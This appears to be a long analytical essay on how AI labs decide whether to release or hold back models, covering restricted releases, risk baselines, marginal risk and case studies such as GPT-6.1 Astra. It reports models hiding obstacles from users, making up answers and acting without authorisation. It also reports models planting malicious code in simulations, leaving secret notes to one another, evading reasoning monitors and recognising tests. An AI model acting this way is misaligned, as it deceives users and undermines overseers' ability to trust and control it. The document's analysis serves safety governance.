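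Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvements came from general methods developed long before the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI had not trained Astra on the simulated test. Chen agreed that models' awareness of being tested was a real problem. The case for release is therefore weaker on the risk from Astra's own behaviour than on the risk from misuse, because OpenAI could directly measure the effect of its restrictions on misuse.

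OpenAI has not published the list of options its leaders considered. According to the system card, an internal report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leaders' conclusion that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch". That conclusion answers a yes-or-no question about one plan, although the question does require the people who want a launch to show that the safeguards work. Stricter plans were possible. In April, Anthropic had limited all access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and OpenAI could have done the same with Astra while other customers kept using GPT-5.6 Sol.

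A restricted release can also be a step toward a wider one. OpenAI planned from the start to give more defenders access to Astra's advanced abilities once it had seen how the testers used them. In November it introduced a specialised model, described in its *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and again offered access through Daybreak. If reviewers accept a release because of its restrictions, they need to know who can later relax them and on what evidence.

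### "Preview" and "experimental"

A label such as "experimental" can make a release sound provisional without restricting it much. Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025, at first for developers and paying subscribers. Within days, it also gave access to free users of its Gemini app, before it had published a model card (its equivalent of a system card).

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told *TechCrunch* that this was because the release was experimental. Google wanted to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before a full launch. The company said it had already done safety testing. By the time it published a first model card in mid-April, it was also selling access to a "preview" version. It declared the model generally available in June.

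The label seems to have affected when Google published its safety information, even though the public could already use the model. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google in an open letter of breaking a commitment to be open about its safety testing. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

Labels do have honest uses. "Preview" warns developers that a model may change or disappear, so they are less likely to build something important on it, and the lab can withdraw it with less disruption. Google called Bard an experiment in 2023 for similar reasons. But the label alone does not reduce the harm a model can do to someone using it today. To tell whether a "preview" differs from an ordinary launch, a committee asked to approve it should find out how many people will have access, which abilities the lab will withhold and whether the release will end unless somebody renews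 it.

### Does a restricted release replace a "yes" or a "no"?

If only a few of a model's abilities are dangerous, a restricted release may be better than either releasing the whole model or withholding it. Withholding it denies users a lot of benefit for little extra safety, while releasing everything exposes the public to a risk that the lab could have avoided. But the option of a restricted release can also give a divided committee a way to approve a model it would otherwise have withheld, even if the restrictions don't address the reason for withholding it.

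Which of these happens depends on what the lab would have done without the restricted option. Let *q* be the chance that it would have released the full model, and *r* the expected harm of the restricted release as a share of the full model's. Assume that the lab always chooses the restricted release when it can, and would otherwise have kept the current model. If *F* is the expected harm of a full release, having the restricted option changes the expected harm by:

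*r* × *F* – *q* × *F* = (*r* – *q*) × *F*

The option of a restricted release reduces harm on average if *q*, the chance that the lab would otherwise have released the full model, is larger than *r*, the share of the risk that remains under the restrictions. If the restrictions remove four-fifths of the risk, *r* is 0.2. A lab that would have released the full model half the time then causes less harm on average once it can restrict releases. A lab that would have released it only one time in ten causes more harm, because it now releases many models that it would have kept back. The extra harm may still be worth accepting if users gain enough from those models.

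Nobody outside OpenAI knows either number for Astra. The test results suggest that the restrictions greatly reduced the risk of misuse, but the tests measured how many tasks the model completed, not how much harm would follow. OpenAI's framework required strong safeguards for a Critical model, so an unrestricted launch was unlikely, and the real alternative may have been a longer delay. But Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week, which would have made a long delay expensive.

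A lab can estimate *q* for its own decisions by asking reviewers to vote on whether to release the full model before anyone proposes restrictions. If most vote to release it, the restrictions are probably an improvement. If most vote against, the people proposing a restricted release should have to show that it removes the reviewers' reasons for refusing.

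## What is a new model's risk compared with?

To decide whether a candidate model is safe enough, reviewers have to compare its risk with a baseline, and the same model can look safe against one baseline and dangerous against another. Labs use four: their own current model, rivals' models, a fixed limit, and the world as it would be without the release.

### One model, four verdicts

Suppose criminals would use a candidate model in 12 serious incidents a year. They use the lab's current model in 10 and a rival's model in 15. The lab has set itself a limit of 8 incidents per model. If it releases the candidate, some criminals will switch to it from the rival's model, which will then be used in 14 incidents instead of 15.

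| Baseline | Incidents at the baseline | Incidents with the candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 10 | 12 | 20% riskier |
| Rival's model | 15 | 12 | 20% safer |
| Fixed limit | 8 | 12 | 50% over the limit |
| World without the release | 25 | 26 | 4% more incidents |

The last row counts both labs' models, so it compares 10 + 15 with 12 + 14. All four verdicts are accurate, and a memo could quote any of them. The current model also exceeds the limit, so the limit alone is no reason to prefer it to the candidate.

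For the release decision, the last row matters most, because it compares what happens if the lab releases the model with what happens if it doesn't. Let *R*₁ be the total risk with the release, *R*₀ the total risk without it and *b* any other baseline:

(*R*₁ – *b*) – (*R*₀ – *b*) = *R*₁ – *R*₀

The baseline cancels out, as the training cost did. It can change the decision only if reviewers judge the candidate by itself, under a rule such as "release it if it is no worse than the rival's model". Labs still have a good reason to use such rules, because testers can run the candidate and the current model side by side, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the lab had chosen differently.

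Psychology gives another reason to expect baselines to matter. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine they had been given 1,000 and to choose between gaining another 500 for certain and tossing a coin to gain either 1,000 or nothing. 84% took the certain 500. Other people imagined they had been given 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and tossing a coin to lose either 1,000 or nothing, and 69% of them gambled. Both groups faced the same final outcomes, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. They seem to have judged those outcomes as changes from the sum they started with. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the choices from the 1979 paper to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries and found largely the same patterns, though some were weaker.

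A reviewer who compares a new model with the current one may see two extra incidents as a loss, while one who compares it with a rival's model may see three fewer as a gain. But release committees also have substantive reasons to choose one baseline over another, so a difference in their verdicts is not necessarily a sign of bias.

### Counting only the risk a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what would exist anyway. A chatbot that explains how to write a fraudulent email, for example, adds little risk if fraudsters already write good ones. In 2024, during a debate over models that anyone can download, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made an influential case for measuring marginal risk. They proposed that analysts establish how much harm people can do with existing tools, and how well existing defences cope, before estimating what a model adds.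 They found that many studies of misuse had skipped this comparison.

OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind in 2024, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. They worked on tasks related to making a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use a version of GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Today's models are far more capable, so the result is out of date, but the experiment shows how to measure added risk directly.

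The argument for using marginal risk in a release decision is that withholding a model prevents only the harm that its release would add. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on the new one will mostly inconvenience honest users.

But marginal risk depends on which existing tools count. If the comparison is with whatever people can use today, the baseline includes last year's chatbots, and each new model adds less risk by comparison. OpenAI partly avoids this problem. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "net new" among the criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it in advance, and the framework itself gives the tools available in 2021 as an example baseline. Under that test, a danger still counts even if other AI models have since made it common.

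### When every lab can point to another

Marginal risk can also mislead when several labs use it at once. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% if neither of two labs releases a dangerous model, 5% if one does and 6% if both do. Each lab expects the other to release, so each calculates that its own model adds only one percentage point. If both release, the risk rises by five points, but their estimates add up to only two.

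Economists often divide such joint effects with the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds across every possible order of acting. Whichever lab releases first adds four points and the other adds one, so each lab's share is 2.5 points. If each had promised to add at most two points, both would break that promise by this measure but keep it by their own measure.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a simpler version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

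The labs' position is less clear-cut than the shooters' because releases usually happen one after another. If a rival has already released a dangerous model and can't take it back, a second lab may do little good by withholding its own. Marginal risk is then a sound guide to what that lab should do alone, but a poor one to how much risk the labs should create together. It is especially poor before anyone has released, because each lab's prediction that the other will release can give the other a reason to do so.

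Labs may also get the comparison wrong. A lab can test a rival's public model, but it can't see most of the rival's safeguards, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that they are weak.

### Ten per cent at a time

Comparing each candidate only with the current model creates a different problem. Suppose a lab accepts models up to 10% riskier than the ones they replace, and every release uses the full allowance. After *n* releases, the risk is 1.1^*n* times the original:

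| Releases | Risk compared with the last model | Risk compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 7 | 1.10 | 1.95 |

If each new model is compared only with its predecessor, and reviewers approve a 10% increase in risk each time, risk nearly doubles after seven releases. At the pace of OpenAI's GPT-4o updates, seven releases would take about 16 months.

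A lab can drift like this without meaning to allow any increase, because tests are imprecise. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of 500 test runs. The margin of error on the difference between two such models is about:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 500) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

A candidate that misbehaved in 13% of runs would do so 30% more often than its baseline, yet the difference would not be statistically significant. The lab could honestly report that the two models performed similarly, and then use the worse one as the baseline for the next release.

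NASA came to tolerate damaged O-rings in much the same way. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette. He said NASA lowered its standards a little after each safe flight "because we got away with it last time".

Successive releases can also become safer, at least in some respects. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face break-in. But the new model was also much better at hacking, and OpenAI's fixed capability levels record that change. The Preparedness Framework calls a capability High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI had described GPT-5.6 as "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability" that stayed below the highest level, and the ratings continued to rise:

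| Model | Released in 2026 | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Critical | High |

These levels describe what a model could do without safeguards, so the risk to the public may not have risen by the same amount. But they show reviewers how much the models' capabilities have grown since July, which a comparison with the previous release would not.

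Developers can also change their fixed limits. Before April 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to release a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. Its updated framework allows it to release models with High capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks tracked under the framework. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them.

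A limit also depends on the tests used to decide whether a model has reached it. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework includes very little detail about these tests. If OpenAI can change how it measures a capability, the same written limit can become easier or harder to reach.

### If a rival releases without safeguards

The April 2025 framework also brought rivals into the baseline. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It set itself four conditions:

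- It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", which the full framework spells out as more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's reason was essentially the argument from marginal risk. In the full framework, it explained that a rival's release could raise the risk of severe harm in the world and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce that risk. OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom.

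Critics thought the clause would encourage such a race anyway. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone" and that competition governs its decisions.

The conditions partly address this criticism. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's scored 80. If a rival released a similar model with safeguards of 20, the fourth condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 21. Other labs with the same clause could follow, so one careless developer could lower standards across the industry, though never below that developer's own level. The third condition is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI would decide what counts as a meaningful increase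 in risk. Since OpenAI must announce any adjustment, outsiders should at least learn when it uses the clause. OpenAI defended the release of GPT-6 Astra by pointing to that model's safeguards rather than to the clause.

OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

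Other labs have reserved similar freedom. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. It promised that if it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

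Meta's February 2025 framework built a comparison with other models into its definition of the critical risk level. A model reached that level if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so one that only matched what a rival's model could already do might stay below it, even without a special clause exempting such models.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when, according to *TIME*, it dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its new policy committed it to matching or surpassing competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Matching rivals can raise a lab's standards as well as lower them, but it makes those standards depend partly on what the rivals do.

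### GPT-6.2 and the model before it

System cards rely heavily on comparisons with an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) named GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model "to baseline against", since there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, it compared them with GPT-6 Astra, having withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after testing.

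*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces OpenAI's main findings. Both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. For example, an agent might find that a file it needs is missing and hand in the finished task without mentioning it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

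The figures appear in 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet also known as GeekPark:

| Test | Earlier model | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed an obstacle | 11.09% | 22.28% |
| Made up an answer when its search tool was broken | 7.58% | 23.00% |

GPT-6.2 Sol concealed obstacles 24.08% of the time in tests that put an obstacle in its way. These rates don't measure how often its reports are misleading overall, but in a single release the rate doubled in the first test and tripled in the second.

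"Similar on most tests" can be accurate and still hide a change of this size. If ten tests start with equal failure rates and one rate doubles while the rest stay the same, the average rises by only 10%. OpenAI listed the worsening among its main findings, so its reviewers could see it directly. They still had to decide whether it mattered, and the Preparedness Framework sets no limit for it, because its tracked categories cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Users also had something to gain from the release, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with less output to pay for.

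Mowshowitz objects even to the reassuring half of the comparison, because GPT-6 Astra already seemed badly aligned to him and he sees little achievement in matching it. He also expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, in which case "similar scores indicate we are losing ground". GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A test flaw that inflates both models' scores equally does little harm to a comparison, but if the newer model is better at recognising tests, it could behave worse in ordinary use despite an equal score.

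The two models' scores must also come from the same version of a test. On 22 September, OpenAI noted in the GPT-6 Astra system card that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. Without those results, a later model's scores could have differed from GPT-6 Astra's simply because the questions had changed.

A new model can look worse against its rivals than against its predecessor. 极客公园 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% on a factual reliability test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, compared with 50% for the previous version and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A reviewer who compared it only with the previous version would see a modest decline in reliability and miss the much larger gap with Gemini.

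Comparing a new model with its predecessor is still a good way to catch faults that the new model has introduced. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside tests of the model's biological risks. The model's abilities showed "mixed changes" from earlier models, with no distinct jump. But when the testers switched off the separate programs that block dangerous requests, an early variant rarely refused to help evade biosecurity screening. GPT-6 Astra had done better in the same situation. The testers told OpenAI, which supplied a variant that refused every such request.

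With all its safeguards on, the model had always refused those requests. A tester who checked only whether the finished product met a fixed standard would have passed it, and OpenAI might have launched a model with one less layer of protection than its predecessor.

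## When have labs held a model back, and why?

In a few known cases, an AI lab has held back a new model because it thought the model was too risky. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. To compare such decisions, it helps to know what would have happened by default if nobody had acted, who could stop the release, what evidence counted, what users had in the meantime and what the lab did next. Labs usually disclose the evidence and their next step, but say little about the default or who could stop the release.

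### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October. On 28 September, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had dropped the launch because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

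Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

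Each fault makes the other more dangerous, because users rely on the model's report to find out that it has overstepped. Suppose a model oversteps in 2% of tasks and hides 10% of those oversteps. Users then miss an overstep in 0.2% of tasks. If both rates double, the figure rises to 0.8%, four times as many.

In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report, Beaumont (2026) quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Its main improvement and one of its main faults may therefore have had the same source. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but it may also try to get past obstacles that are meant to stop it.

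Users kept GPT-6 Astra, which also had faults. On the day the news broke, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), an article for the AI newsletter Transformer, describes some of these attacks. The model invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

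After rejecting one model, OpenAI went on releasing others from the same generation. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, mentions two cheaper ones, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers Terra and includes tests of whether it respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

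### Cancelled or delayed?

News reports disagreed about what OpenAI had done. The Associated Press wrote that it was "delaying" the model, and the *Journal* that it was "scrapping" the release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. "Delaying" suggests that the model will eventually be released and only the date is in doubt, while "scrapping" suggests that GPT-6 Astra will stay in place until somebody makes a case for a different model.

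Both words are partly right. OpenAI gave up one version but, according to Jackson, said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. A base model is the product of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training shapes how it behaves. Keeping the base model made cancelling less wasteful than it looked, so anyone reluctant to throw away expensive work had less reason to object.

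OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared in October, between two and a half and seven weeks earlier. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a test of long professional tasks, on which the new model scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. But Keverenge reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops, confusing answers and tasks that the models marked as finished too soon. OpenAI thought some reviewers had missed its last-minute improvements.

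OpenAI also found before launch that the GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refused. Mowshowitz notes that this only partly solved the problem. The case shows that OpenAI sometimes responds to a worse test result by changing the model and launching it anyway.

GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to leave obstacles out of its reports resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much more deceptive, or its unauthorised actions may have been the decisive problem, since GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Alternatively, OpenAI may have become more tolerant of deception between September and November. Outsiders would need scores for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests to tell these explanations apart.

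### How did OpenAI decide?

The public accounts show that researchers raised concerns, that OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, and that the company thought the result fell short of its standard. They leave unclear who made the final decision, what score would have been good enough, and whether OpenAI would have launched the model if nobody had objected. Its leaders could have considered a restricted release, a shorter delay for repairs, or a full launch with tighter monitoring, but the accounts do not list the options they saw.

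In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), several academics pointed to such gaps. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such choices. He said OpenAI had not publicly defined the terms it used for the model's faults. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also welcomed the decision, but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

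Baronchelli found it peculiar that anyone was debating whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison assumes a fixed standard that every product must meet. But users who could not have GPT-6.1 Astra kept using GPT-6 Astra, so they also needed to know which of the two models was less safe.

OpenAI framed this decision differently from the GPT-4o update in April 2025. For that update, the company asked whether to "withhold" it because testers were uneasy, which left the testers to justify stopping it. In September 2026, Jain spoke of a bar that the model had to meet, which leaves the model's supporters to show that it is good enough. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had also promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch.

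This is consistent with OpenAI having moved the burden of proof and decided differently as a result, but the evidence of problems was also stronger in 2026. In 2025 some testers felt that something was off, while in 2026 the model did badly on tests of the faults that worried people. A lab could ask the same question both times and reasonably give different answers. Like OpenAI's sentence about withholding, Jain's remark also came after the decision, so it may not match how anyone put the question internally.

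### Other models that labs held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, but released only a small version. It worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own copy. OpenAI had no chatbot business and no customers waiting for an upgrade, so holding the model back cost it little revenue.

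In July 2025, OpenAI also delayed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), Sam Altman postponed the launch about a week before it was due, without setting a new date, because the team needed more time to test high-risk areas. Aidan Clark, who led the research, explained that "this one can't be deprecated". A lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. OpenAI released the model in August.

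In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

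OpenAI's delay to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 overlapped with its pause in training. After two weeks, OpenAI resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra until it had set new security requirements. It restarted the main run on 28 August, but at the start of September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes two separate steps the company took on 30 November, which some headlines merged. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. That model doesn't exist yet, so the delay affects users only later. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic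 also paused general releases of new frontier models, which can keep a finished model from users, until it had better filters against misuse.

| Case | Main evidence against release | What users kept | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of large-scale misuse | Smaller versions | Full release after nine months |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Unfinished tests of high-risk areas | OpenAI's other models | Release the next month |
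| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Hacking ability | Earlier Claude models | Related model with safeguards in June |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Hacking ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gated release in September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Deception and unauthorised action | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic's general releases, 2026 | Weak misuse filters | Existing Claude models | Pause in force in early December |

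In every case the lab itself announced the hold, and no public account describes a safety team or an outside body with the power to impose one. It is mostly unknown whether the models would have been released by default if nobody had made a further decision. Two of them had planned launch dates, but those launches may still have needed another approval.

Anthropic's pause on general releases is the clearest exception. New frontier models stay out of general release until the company decides that its filters are good enough, so the default is not to release. The training delay is tied to a date instead. When January comes, people at Anthropic may expect training to start unless somebody argues for a longer delay.

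### Competition, revenue, governments and incidents

Labs may have held these models back for reasons largely unrelated to framing. Competition and revenue usually favour a launch. Jackson points out that a lab gains financially from having the best model on the market, and that some users responded to the GPT-6.1 Astra news by promising to switch to Anthropic. The announcement also came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to have no new flagship model.

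Still, OpenAI may have lost fairly little by holding the model back. Its customers kept a strong model, cheaper models from the new generation were on the way, and a better flagship arrived within weeks. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would only have meant having a somewhat better model until then. A start-up with one product, or a lab that had fallen far behind its rivals, would have had more to lose.

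Some sceptics expected a different commercial motive for calling a model dangerous, which is to make it sound powerful. Jackson anticipated this charge and thought it weak, because many people who work on AI sincerely believe in the dangers and investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk about safety. That reaction would give a company a reason to release the model quietly, but investors might dislike another accident even more. Incentives can therefore explain both releasing a model and holding it back, so citing them is informative only if someone specifies in advance which incentive should be stronger.

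Commercial incentives alone don't explain why labs in similar positions behaved differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some work on its models, days after Anthropic had argued that its existing precautions made a slowdown unnecessary. Both companies were preparing for expected share sales. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused too, so either its view of the risk or the pressures on it had changed.

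Government pressure could have influenced the timing. Beaumont notes that OpenAI confirmed its decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump, while companies faced demands to take more responsibility for misuse of their models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was expected to attend, and could have cited the cancelled launch as evidence that the company was acting responsibly. But the *Journal* broke the story, so its reporting may have influenced the date as much as OpenAI did, and the model could have failed its tests in any week.

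The US government also reportedly asked labs to hold back GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable earlier in 2026. If it did, those holds are weak evidence of how the labs framed their own decisions, because the request came from outside and refusing could have harmed the labs.

Recent incidents fit the timing best. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret notes on a message board for months before the Hugging Face break-in. The company had been closely monitoring only its "highest risk workloads". A week before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. After these incidents, a model that was more inclined to overstep and less honest about it would have looked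 worse in September than in the spring.

According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during cyber tests. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Yet OpenAI was the first to announce a pause, perhaps because breaking into a real company's systems was harder to dismiss than misbehaviour in a test.

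An incident can affect a release decision in three ways at once. It is evidence that the risk is higher than people thought, so a careful lab should respond to it. It also makes another accident more damaging to the lab, because regulators and customers will be less forgiving. And it makes holding back feel normal, so reviewers may expect to regret a launch more than a delay. Only the last is a framing effect. Labs have also held models back without a recent disaster, as with GPT-2 and the open-weight model.

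### Why one decision can't settle the question

The simple model of the default's pull shows why framing is so hard to separate from incentives. In it, a lab accepts any risk below (*B* + *k*) / *H*, where *k* is the bonus for the default. If the benefit *B* to everyone, including users, is 10 and the harm *H* is 200, an unbiased lab (*k* = 0) accepts any risk below 5%.

Suppose a lab releases a model with a 6% risk. Release may have been the default, which added a bonus of 5 and raised the limit to 7.5%. Or the default may have had no effect, but the lab valued beating a rival at 5, which raised *B* to 15 and the limit to 7.5%. The lab makes the same decision in both cases.

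| What influenced the lab | *B* | *k* | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release was the default | 10 | +5 | 7.5% |
| It wanted to beat a rival | 15 | 0 | 7.5% |
| Holding back was the default | 10 | –5 | 2.5% |
| It feared bad publicity from a launch | 5 | 0 | 2.5% |

A decision to hold back a model with a 4% risk is just as ambiguous, as the last two rows show. A lab could also hold the model back because it overestimates the risk, even if neither a default nor a commercial motive influenced the decision.

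Incentives can also act through framing. A manager who fears a rival may schedule an early launch, and testers then have to justify stopping it. The manager wouldn't have set the early date without the rival, and the testers might have won the argument if that date hadn't been set. Incentives and framing both explain such a launch, but they suggest different remedies. The lab can't remove the rival, but it could change what happens when testers and managers disagree.

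### Knowing how it turned out

People who look back on a release already know what followed, and hindsight bias leads them to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read about a war between British and Gurkha forces in 1814. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who were told that the British had won judged that the chance had been 57%.

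Outcome bias is a tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result, even when the person who made it could not have known more. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and increase his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the decision higher when they read that the man had survived than when he had died. When asked, students said that they shouldn't take outcomes into account, but they did. Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people in 2023 and found a larger effect.

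The GPT-4o update of April 2025 now looks like an obvious mistake, partly because we know how the model behaved. If it had behaved well, few people would remember that some testers found it slightly off. Hindsight can also make a reasonable delay look silly, as with the nine months OpenAI took to release the full GPT-2 model, because nothing terrible happened afterwards. If the risk of serious misuse had been 10%, nine out of ten such delays would look unnecessary in retrospect.

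One disaster is strong evidence that a launch was riskier than it seemed, but one uneventful launch is very weak evidence that it was safe. Suppose an observer thinks a launch was equally likely to carry a 5% or a 20% risk of harm. If harm follows, the probability that the risk was 20% rises from 50% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. If no harm follows, that probability falls only to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46%.

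A cancelled launch is even harder to judge, because nobody finds out what the model would have done. In another experiment, on gambles for money, Baron and Hershey found that people rated a choice more highly when the option not taken had turned out badly. Nobody can make that comparison for GPT-6.1 Astra, because its launch was cancelled. If it would have been harmless, its would-be users lost some benefit without knowing it, whereas victims of a bad launch can complain. The public record of mistakes will therefore contain far more harmful launches than needless delays, even if labs make both equally often.

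### The cases nobody hears about

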